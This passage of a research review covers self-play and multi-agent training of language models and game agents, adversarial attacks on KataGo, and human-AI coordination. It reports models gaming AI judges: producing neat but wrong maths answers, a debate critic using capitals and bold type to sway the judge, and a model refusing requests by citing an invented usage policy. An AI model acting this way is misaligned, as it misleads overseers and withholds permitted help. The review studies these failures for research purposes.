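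Most of the benefit may come from giving the proposer and the solver separate adapters. A single pair set up this way also avoided the collapse, and it beat one shared adapter on most benchmarks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues call this separation the primary driver of the improvement. A pool of rivals adds variety, but the results are weaker evidence that the pool is necessary.

Separating the roles does not fully solve the problem either. Bailey and colleagues also trained the proposer and solver separately, but their proposer still drifted, this time towards needlessly complex problems rather than easy ones. The greater complexity of PopuLoRA's programs therefore does not by itself show that its problems stayed useful, although its test scores suggest that they did. PopuLoRA's training was also much shorter, with at most about 460,000 attempts across its four solvers. The Lean problems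 began to deteriorate badly only after about 4 million generated outputs.

A single model does not always settle on easy problems. Chae and colleagues took 800 questions from different stages of Absolute Zero's training and found that later ones were harder and led to longer answers. The collapse that PopuLoRA prevents may therefore depend partly on how Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained their single adapter.

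### Does the base model set a limit?

Bailey and colleagues write that, in principle, "nothing bounds" the learning of self-play algorithms. A model can exhaust a fixed set of problems, but a proposer can always write a harder one, and the Lean compiler can check a proof that nobody has seen.

Chae and colleagues argue that the base model sets a limit on improvement. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that the solver produces, so if the base model would never produce a certain solution, no reward can make it more likely, whoever wrote the problem.

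Taken literally, this limit excludes very little, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. In practice, a solution is out of reach if the solver is unlikely to find it in the number of attempts it can make. Suppose a proof needs four steps and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one right. It will find the whole proof about once in 100 million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 50%, it will succeed about once in 16 attempts. A good series of problems could therefore bring a solution within reach, provided that the model sometimes gets the individual steps right.

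To test the limit, Chae and colleagues measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts was correct. Models trained with Absolute Zero did better than their base models when $k$ was small but worse when $k$ was large, which suggests that training made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. However, the base models' advantage at large $k$ was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not clearly show that training expanded or reduced what the models could solve. It covered one method and models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

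The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Bailey and colleagues. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to solve 1,346 of their problems in 4 million generated outputs, while their self-play method solved almost 10% of these in 8 million. The result is encouraging, but the comparison favours self-play, which had twice as many outputs. The researchers also selected the problems because one run of ordinary reinforcement learning had failed on them, and a second run might have solved some of them too.

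Self-play also did better than sampling many answers from the untrained model. After 6.3 million outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. But the larger model had only four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one had trained on the same problems throughout and used about 1,900 outputs for each.

The fitted curve also predicts that even the best version would level off with about a third of the problems unsolved. This doesn't settle the argument, because its formula has a ceiling built in. Some of the unsolved problems may also be impossible to prove. A program translated them into Lean, and the researchers relied on GPT-5 mini to remove any that translation errors had made unprovable, but it may have missed some.

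## What happens when a model, not a rule, picks the winner?

Essays, advice and most office work, such as reports and plans, have no rule that decides a winner. Code can be tested, but code that passes every test may still be hard to maintain.

Developers can still set up a contest by having a judge model compare two answers to the same question and reinforcing the one it picks. The competing answer can come from a person, another model or a second attempt by the model being trained.

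### Human answers as the winners

SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, avoids the judge by declaring the winner in advance. Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). It starts with a set of questions and human answers. In each round, the previous version of the model answers the same questions, and the new version learns to tell the two kinds of answer apart. For a human answer $y$ and an old model's answer $y'$, training minimises

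$$\log\left(1+e^{-[h(y)-h(y')]}\right), \qquad h(y)=\lambda\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the scale. The loss falls as the new model raises the probability of the human answer relative to the old model's answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. People write A 80% of the time, and the old model writes it 50% of the time. In 40% of pairs the human answer is A and the model's is B, in 10% the reverse is true, and in the rest the answers match and have no effect. Training therefore favours A four times as often as B. If $\lambda$ is 1, the loss is lowest when the new model writes A 80% of the time, as people do. In the next round, each kind of mismatched pair makes up 16% of the total, so the two cancel and learning stops.

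With any number of answers, once the model writes like the people in the data, each pair of answers is equally likely to appear in either order, so the loss is lowest if the new model doesn't change. SPIN therefore doesn't train a model to surpass the human answers, and it treats the human answer as the winner even where the model's is better.

### Opponents from a rated pool

*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) used three other models as opponents to go beyond a fixed set of human answers. A judge model, Qwen3-14B, picked the winner. The learner, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It also received 0 if its answer was more than 300 words longer than its opponent's, because judges tend to favour long answers.

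The learner had an Elo rating $R$, which rose when the learner won more often than expected. Opponent $k$, with rating $R_k$, received a share of the games proportional to $e^{-|R-R_k|/T}$, so the learner most often played opponents of similar strength. The learner started at 1,350 and the opponents at 1,400, 1,700 and 2,000. With $T=200$, their initial shares were 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%. By the time the learner reached 2,300, the shares had reversed, and the strongest opponent played 78.6% of the games.

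The table shows results after 500 training steps. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers an answer to a reference model's, and the adjusted figure corrects for length. In MT-Bench, a model scores conversations out of 10.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 33.6% | 7.84 |
| Scores from a reward model, no opponent | 49.0% | 37.4% | 7.79 |
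| Against Qwen2.5-14B only | 48.2% | 35.8% | 7.99 |
| Against Qwen2.5-32B only | 51.2% | 35.6% | 7.89 |
| Against Qwen3-8B only | 46.5% | 34.3% | 7.86 |
| Against the rated pool | 51.2% | 38.0% | 7.82 |

The pool did no better than the best single opponent on the raw win rate, and only slightly better on the length-adjusted win rate. Adjusting for length also reduces its gain over the untrained model from about 18 points to 4, so longer answers probably account for much of the improvement, despite the 300-word rule.

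Zhao and colleagues say the MT-Bench score was low because Qwen3-8B, the main opponent by then, had deteriorated. But the program had generated all the opponents' answers before training, so this opponent could not change. The falling scores they cite are those of the learner that trained against it.

They also tested the judge on pairs of creative-writing samples that experts had marked from 1 to 5. When the experts' marks differed by one point, the judge preferred the sample they had marked higher 55% of the time. When the marks differed by two or three points, it did so about 64% of the time. This was a weak signal, but better than having the same judge mark samples one at a time, which produced marks that had almost no correlation with the experts'.

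In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained every model in the pool and had the models judge one another. Two models answer a question, and the others score both answers from 1 to 10, with more weight given to judges that have won more of their own contests. A separate algorithm chooses the questions, favouring those that are hard but still answerable and that produce a useful gap between the two scores. The researchers compare this algorithm to the leader in a Stackelberg game, where one player moves first and the others react, because it commits to a question before the models respond.

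The tests of pool size used MATH, a set of competition math problems. Pools of four, six and eight models scored 87.5%, 88.0% and 86.5%, compared with 85.7% for a single model. The margin of error is about 2 points either way, so the results don't show that any of these sizes is best.

Hahn and colleagues also compared four ways of choosing opponents. Accuracy was 86.1% when models met the opponent whose reputation differed most from their own and 87.5% when they met the one whose reputation was closest. It was 87.8% when the gap grew during training and 86.5% under the default rule, which shrinks the gap. However, the default ran for eight rounds and the others for two, and the researchers say the results are not directly comparable.

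### Convincing wrong answers

Giving more weight to successful judges helps protect against one bad judge, but not against mistakes that all the judges share. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) looked for such mistakes in grade-school mathematics, where the correct answers are known and can be hidden from the judge.

1. Qwen3-4B answered each of 128 questions four times.
2. The same model judged whether each attempt was correct, without seeing the right answer.
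3. The program paired an attempt that the judge had accepted with one it had rejected and trained the model to prefer the accepted one.
4. The updated model repeated the process.

After training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the model's answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 71.6%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. About four in five answers were wrong, so the judge's acceptance rate greatly overstated the model's accuracy.

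The judge's pass rate $p$ has two parts:

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy, $t$ is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the run Zhou examined with several judges, $t$ stayed at about 96% while $f$ rose from 65% to 91%. Of every 100 answers, the judge accepted about 51 wrong ones before training and 72 afterwards.

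This happens because the judge can pick a winner even when every attempt is wrong. If each of four attempts had an independent 20% chance of being correct, all four would be wrong on 41% of questions. If the judge accepted some of them, training would reinforce whatever made those wrong answers look right. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were neatly set out but contained arithmetic errors. They were also shorter on average than before, so the model had not simply learned to write more.

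A control run confirms that the judge's reward was responsible. Zhou kept the same data and learning method but rewarded answers for matching the correct one. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by 3 points.

The size of the effect depends on how often the model is wrong, since the gap between $p$ and $a$ cannot exceed $1-a$. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When it could reason, its accuracy before training was 84%, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. The 74-point gap is therefore the result of a stress test, though a model working on problems near the limit of its ability would also be wrong often. The effect also varied between runs, appearing in three out of five with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge.

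### Why a second opinion didn't help

Zhou then showed the same answers to judges that had played no part in training, including models from other companies.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Correct answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 95% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 75% | 65% |
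| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% | 55% | 75% | 64% |

Llama looks the most resistant, but it also began to reject more correct answers. After training, it accepted 65% of correct answers and 57% of wrong ones, so its verdict was only weak evidence of whether an answer was correct.

According to Zhou, this happens because none of these judges checks the answer independently. Each one estimates how plausible the answer looks, and all of them rate a tidy solution with a small arithmetic error as plausible. Their errors therefore overlap. All three families accepted 581 of the wrong answers, when about 497 would be expected if they had erred independently. Requiring the judges to agree removes mistakes that only one of them makes, but training had pushed the model towards wrong answers that all of them accept.

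Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward increased the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted, from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also accepted more of them.

When Zhou only instructed the judge to recompute the problem, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's reduced that to 1.2%, even though it could see the model's answer throughout. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, and Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it could reason.

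In another run, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and its verdict became the reward. This prevented the deception, as the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy barely improved. The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that it can match exactly. It can't be applied directly to open-ended work, where two good essays on the same question may share almost no sentences.

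### Judges that reason before scoring

For open-ended tasks, a judge could instead reason at length before giving its verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treating the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, used the judges to train other models, and had gpt-oss-120b evaluate the results. The reward came from a judge, as in the contests above, but the models being trained did not face an opponent in the main experiments.

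With judges that scored answers immediately, the learners' rewards kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. With judges that reasoned first, the learners scored very well with gpt-oss-120b too, but the researchers found that these scores were misleading when they read the answers.

A model trained from Llama-3.1-8B learned to refuse requests by claiming that they broke a usage policy it had invented, then adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The researchers had already added a rule and formatting safeguards to the judge's prompt to prevent this kind of manipulation. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, which GPT-4.1 judges, the model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini-2.0-flash and ranked above several much stronger models.

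The small judge that trained the model, the large model used as ground truth and the judge in a public benchmark all rated these refusals higher. A better judge had made the problem harder to notice, because the usual check, scoring with a stronger model, now gave the same wrong answer.

### Giving the judge a critic

Google DeepMind gives the judge an opponent's criticism as well as the answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests this form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) on competition mathematics. One player, Alice, proposes a solution, and the other, Bob, argues that it is wrong. A judge model reads the exchange and decides whether Alice was correct, and that decision becomes the reward. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer.

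Brown-Cohen and Kenton report on DeepMind's alignment blog that when Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her true accuracy rose briefly and then fell. With Bob, accuracy reached a higher level and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training with the judge alone and the best from training with the correct answers. If those two figures were 60% and 80%, for example, debate would reach about 69%.

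This comparison may understate the benefit, because it uses the peak of the run without Bob, which developers could find only by checking against correct answers. On a task with no such answers, they might train well past the peak.

But Bob learned to manipulate the judge too. He pointed out real mistakes, but he also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of his visible replies, accuracy collapsed. The prompt in the full paper limits a reply to 150 words, excluding private reasoning hidden from the judge and the other player.

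Brown-Cohen and Kenton think Bob has an advantage because he can fit his criticism to a solution he has already read. They accept that this puts useful pressure on Alice, but worry that the word limit also prevents some valid criticism. They have not yet tested the method on open-ended tasks, which are the main reason for using a judge. An essay may have no decisive error for Bob to find, so success in mathematics is limited evidence that debate would help on such tasks.

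### Hiding a fact for the judges to find

SpyRL changes the task so that the judges' verdicts can be checked against a correct answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, based it on the party game Who Is the Spy? Five players summarise the same document, but one player, the spy, gets a copy missing a continuous 20% of the text. The players then read all five summaries and vote on who the spy is. The program has a record of who the spy is, so it can reward each correct vote.

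The writers' rewards depend on the votes. Let $m_u$ be the number of votes for the spy, $m_j$ the number for ordinary player $j$, and $\bar m$ the average for the four ordinary players. Then

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta(m_u-\bar m), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_u-\bar m)-\lambda(m_j-\bar m)$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the two parts. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes and one ordinary player gets the other two. The spy earns −2.5, the suspected player earns −0.875, and the other three earn 1.125 each, for a total of zero. An ordinary player can therefore lose by writing a summary that looks as if it came from an incomplete document.

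Rules check the voters, but a writer's reward still comes from models' opinions, and the published algorithm labels that reward non-verifiable. Unlike a fixed judge, a voter loses reward whenever a spy deceives it, so it has an incentive to learn to recognize new tricks as they appear. But voters learn to spot missing information, which is only one kind of poor writing, so a dull story based on the full prompt might attract no votes.

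In a creative writing test, ten PhD students ranked stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the SpyRL version of Qwen3-4B to the untrained one in 80% of cases on one benchmark and 85% on the other. This human ranking matters more because most of the paper's other evidence on writing quality comes from GPT-4o, and trained models can easily get undeserved high scores from automatic judges.

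Wang and colleagues also compared SpyRL with training in which GPT-4o scored each story against written criteria. The scoring cost about $900. When GPT-4o compared stories from the two models, it picked SpyRL's 48–49% of the time, even though the other model had trained on GPT-4o's scores.

What the model learns depends on the game. Training on story writing made Qwen3-4B slightly better at summaries, and training on summaries improved its stories. Training on the mathematical version made it worse at both, and GPT-4o preferred its stories to the untrained model's only 41% of the time.

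## Why can an agent that beats its whole pool fail against outsiders?

An agent can have weaknesses that no member of its pool exploits, even when exact rules decide the winner and there is no judge to fool. These weaknesses may appear when it meets an attacker trained to find them, a human partner with different habits, or a weak player whose mistakes it never learned to punish.

### Opponents that win lying down

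Bansal and colleagues trained their simulated athletes against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested whether this training had made the athletes hard to beat. They froze each athlete's policy, which they called the victim, and trained a new opponent from scratch against it. This attacker had no access to the victim's network and was rewarded only for the result of each match. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victim, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

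In one contest, a runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. The published blocker won 47% of games, while an attacker playing as the blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Attackers that played as goalkeepers never stood up either. In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the attacker won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less than ordinary opponents did.

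To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the information about the opponent's position with fixed values from a typical start.

| | Runner can see its opponent | Runner cannot see its opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker wins | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker wins | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse when it couldn't see a normal blocker, but it became almost unbeatable when it couldn't see the attacker. The attacker was therefore winning because the sight of its posture led the runner's network to produce bad movements, not because it blocked the runner's way. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the runner and the wrestlers, so strange behavior alone doesn't explain the attacker's success.

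Adding an attacker to the pool can protect an agent from that attacker without protecting it from new ones. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against a mixture of the attacker and the normal blocker, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, while the normal blocker's rose from 48% to 57%. They then trained another attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new attacker had to trip the runner to win, so retraining did seem to stop the runner from losing to an opponent's posture alone.

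### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated athletes were clumsy by human standards, and a stronger agent might not have had the same weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

1. The attacker starts with a random network and plays an early version of KataGo that does not search.
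2. It learns only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's would teach it to play like KataGo.
3. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In ordinary self-play, a program uses its own network for both sides.
4. Once the attacker wins often enough, the program replaces its opponent with a later version of KataGo, and eventually lets KataGo search more deeply.

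Training the first attacker took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained a second attacker.

Training the second attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. The table shows how often the attacker won when KataGo played without the ban on early passing.

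| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet an adversary beats it in 97.3% of games. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the adversary averages 0.946 per game, so KataGo's exploitability at this setting is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. That is close to the exploitability of a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock. Deeper search helps, but 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

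The attacker beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. This cycle fits poorly with the spinning-top picture, in which cycles should become rarer as players get stronger. In the layered version of that theory, all members of a cycle belong to the same layer, so a single layer would have to stretch from amateurs to a superhuman program. The proof that a large enough pool guarantees progress would then require a pool as large as that layer.

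People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several other Go programs this way. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but both programs are superhuman and the attacker loses to amateurs.

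### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. The first was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might judge groups of stones by a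 local rule that fails on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it reached the level of top human players.

| Defence | How the new attacker won | Program's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Capturing a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
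| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Provoking a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Capturing a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race, attacker from the ninth round | Capturing a ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race, separately trained attacker | Capturing a ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Capturing a ring | 65,536 | 78% |

One attack exploited a new weakness by getting KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing. The other attacks varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it. To a person, these rings look much alike and are equally easy to handle. KataGo had learned to beat all eight earlier attackers during the arms race, but this training did not reliably help it against new versions of the ring.

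The defences did make attacks require more computing. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat, but at 4,096 simulations it won only 4% of games. KataGo has continued to train since May 2024, so the 56% does not describe the current version.

Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem. An opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge. They suggest methods such as PSRO or DeepNash as possible remedies but did not test them.

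Newer programs trained by self-play, such as Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent, have done well in long matches against determined people, but KataGo's history suggests that people can miss a program's weaknesses. Many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo after its release in 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either of its weaknesses before they trained programs to attack it. Attacking the newer programs in a similar way would test them harder than more matches against people would.

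### Partners with different habits

An agent that plays close to equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game is fairly safe against an unfamiliar opponent. That safety disappears when the players share a goal. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses the move that leads to 8 points if the human also plays well, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1.

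An agent can fail with an outsider even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose two people meet in a corridor and pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each habit is an equilibrium. An agent trained with a copy of itself might learn to keep left and never collide in training, but it would collide every time with a partner who keeps right, even though that habit is just as good.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a plate for a shared reward of 20 points. One set of agents learned by self-play, another in a population, and a third alongside a model that imitated people. The researchers built this model from some of the roughly 16 games played by pairs of people that they had recorded in each kitchen. They then paired all the agents with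 a second imitation model, built from the remaining games.

The agents trained by self-play and in a population did very well with themselves but much worse with the simulated human. Agents trained with a human model did much better with the simulated human than they did. The pattern with real people was the same but weaker. In a typical failure, the human goes for a plate although fetching an onion would be more efficient. An agent that expects the human to choose efficiently also goes for a plate, so nobody fetches the onion.

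The population did not solve the problem, because agents that share a reward and train together tend to settle on the same habits. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) therefore trained 32 cooks separately, each by self-play from a different random start. They saved copies of each cook at the start of training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. A new agent then learned to work with all 96 frozen copies. They called this method fictitious co-play.

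Fictitious self-play uses old versions to prevent cycling, but here they represent less skilled partners. The table shows the average number of soups the pair delivered per game.

| Test partner | Trained with old versions | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Model that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New agents from self-play | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Agent that acts at random | 8.6 | 1.0 |

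In a study with 114 people, agents trained by fictitious co-play scored higher than agents trained by self-play, with a population, or with a model of human play. Participants also preferred working with the fictitious co-play agents. The pool contained no human data, so differences in skill and habit among its members were enough to prepare the agents for people in this game.

An agent can fail with a partner whose goals differ from those of every partner in its pool. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, in which a person chooses to cook only tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Every partner in its pool had trained to maximise the game's score, so none preferred tomato soup.

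Another way to add variety is to train with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained this way, CoMeDi, with 25 people. In one kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), so it is encouraging but not strong evidence that such agents match expert partners in general.

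Competitive games with more than two players have a similar problem. In no-press Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe and cannot talk to one another, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. In 2021 Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent for this game entirely by self-play. A two-player version reached superhuman strength, but in the full game the agent's way of playing was incompatible with that of agents based on human games. Both ways of playing may be close to an equilibrium, but a player who uses one can do badly against six players who use the other.

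### A pool that teaches cooperation

Negotiation mixes shared and opposed interests. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so agents that each maximise their own reward easily settle into mutual defection.

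When the game is repeated, however, the best choice depends on the partner. Over ten rounds with a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, constant defection earns 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. With a partner who always defects, the same two policies earn 10 and 0. An agent that meets both kinds of partner can earn more by working out which one it is facing.

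As VentureBeat reports, a Google team used this idea in 2026, training agents against a mixed pool in which some opponents were also learning and others followed fixed rules. The agents weren't told who they were playing and had to infer it from the moves. They learned to cooperate stably in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and did better than agents that had been told about their opponents. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, recommends that developers use such mixed pools to train systems of several language-model agents.

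The result supports the case for variety, since nobody wrote a reward for cooperation. But the repeated prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, and a partner's policy is fairly easy to infer from a short record. A business negotiation has far more ways to cooperate and to cheat, so the experiment provides only limited evidence that the method would work there.

### Weak players

Equilibrium play is safe against strong opponents, but it does not win as much as possible from weak ones. In poker, it profits from some mistakes but often wins only a small part of what it could from them. In Leduc hold'em, the equilibrium policy wins about 0.37 big blinds per hand from a "maniac" who chooses to raise 95% of the time, while a best response would win 2.37.

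Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained an agent to take advantage of such players. The agent played against a small league of its strongest past versions, a larger store of other past versions, and a set of hand-written players with typical human faults, such as calling every bet or folding almost every hand. It also received a record of its earlier hands against the same opponent, which a separate part of its network summarised before each decision.

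The table gives the agent's average winnings per hand against the flawed players in the pool and against others it had never played against. The last column gives the average that a best response to each player would win.

| Game and opponents | Equilibrium policy | AlphaExploitem, record hidden | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, in the pool | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
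| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn poker, in the pool | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn poker, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as equilibrium play in every comparison. Without its record of earlier hands, the agent did no better than equilibrium play against new opponents.

Murgoci and colleagues conclude that the agent exploits new opponents as well as familiar ones. In Leduc poker it won slightly more from the new opponents, but they also made bigger mistakes. The agent's share of what a best response would win fell from 72% against familiar opponents to 60% against new ones. In Kuhn poker it fell from over 90% to about half. So the skill carried over to new opponents, but a good part of it was specific to the players in the pool.

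Exploiting others can also make an agent exploitable. A player who always chooses paper against someone who favours rock will lose every round if the opponent switches to scissors. Murgoci and colleagues checked that AlphaExploitem lost only a little to an equilibrium policy, but such a policy does not adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. They did not train an attacker against their agent. An attacker might play badly until the agent adjusted, then switch. Nearly all the flawed players in the tests kept to one style, although one in Kuhn poker changed style every 50 hands.

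### Would a more varied pool be enough?

An agent trained against a finite pool sees only a small fraction of the game's possible positions. AlphaZero's 21 million training games of Go contained roughly 3 billion positions, while Go has about $10^{172}$. The network has to generalise to the rest. Networks like this usually generalise very well, which is why KataGo beats people whose games it has never seen, but an attacker is trained to find the positions where they generalise badly.

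The other two failures come from the same kind of gap. If every partner in the pool keeps left, the agent gets no practice with someone who keeps right. If every opponent is strong, serious mistakes are rare, and the agent gains little from learning to punish them.

Self-play is unlikely to fill these gaps by itself, because each update changes a policy only slightly. A strong Go program that moved a little towards the ring attacker's style would mostly play worse. AlphaStar had the same difficulty with aircraft. An attacker that starts from a random network has no strong play to lose and needs to beat only one frozen opponent.

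One reply is that designers should add more variety or train more exploiters, and there is evidence for this. Exploiters made AlphaStar's league much harder to exploit, and fictitious co-play made agents better partners. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Their arms race also didn't test variety fairly, because each attacker continued from the one before and all of them captured rings.

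The main objection to training attackers is the amount of computing it takes. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Training seven separate attackers, each with as much computing as the original ring attacker, would take about as much as training KataGo itself. This would matter less if learning to defend against one ring attack taught a program to defend against all of them. KataGo did not learn such a general defense from its training on ring positions, so variety alone is not enough.

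To play well with partners or against weak players, the agent also has to recognise whom it is facing. In the corridor, an agent that cannot tell the two kinds of partner apart will collide half the time if both are equally common, however many of each it trained with. AlphaExploitem shows the same thing. Hiding the agent's record of earlier hands removed about half its winnings in Leduc poker and more in Kuhn poker. A varied pool gives an agent a reason to adapt, but the agent also needs information about its current partner or opponent and a network that can use that information.

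Adapting might help against attackers too. In the attacks on the simulated athletes and on KataGo, the victim did not learn while the attacker practised, so it could lose to the same trick thousands of times. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating the program while someone is trying to exploit it. The attacker would then have no fixed target, but opponents would also be able to influence what the program learns.

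## Does a rising rating within the pool show that the agent is improving?

Self-play keeps matches even, so the win rate stays at 50% whether the two sides improve or get worse at the same rate. SPIRAL's steady 50% win rate, for example, could not show whether its language model was improving.

Biologists call a similar situation the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A species may adapt constantly and still only keep level with its rivals, because they adapt too. Cliff and Miller's 1995 paper *Tracking the Red Queen* is about measuring progress when two evolving populations compete.

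A changing score can be as hard to interpret as a constant one. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026), Anne, Turati and colleagues evolved both sides of several contests, including a cat-and-mouse game. If the cats start catching more mice, they may have become better hunters, or the mice may have become worse at escaping. Selecting the cat with the highest score can therefore mean selecting the one that faced the worst mouse.

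Watson and Pollack studied such failures in 2001 with games in which each player is a set of numbers, so its true quality is known. One failure is a lost gradient, where one side wins every game and the results no longer distinguish a slightly better loser from a slightly worse one. Another is narrow focus, where opponents test only some skills and the rest decline unnoticed. The third is cycling, which can make an agent worse even though it wins at every step.

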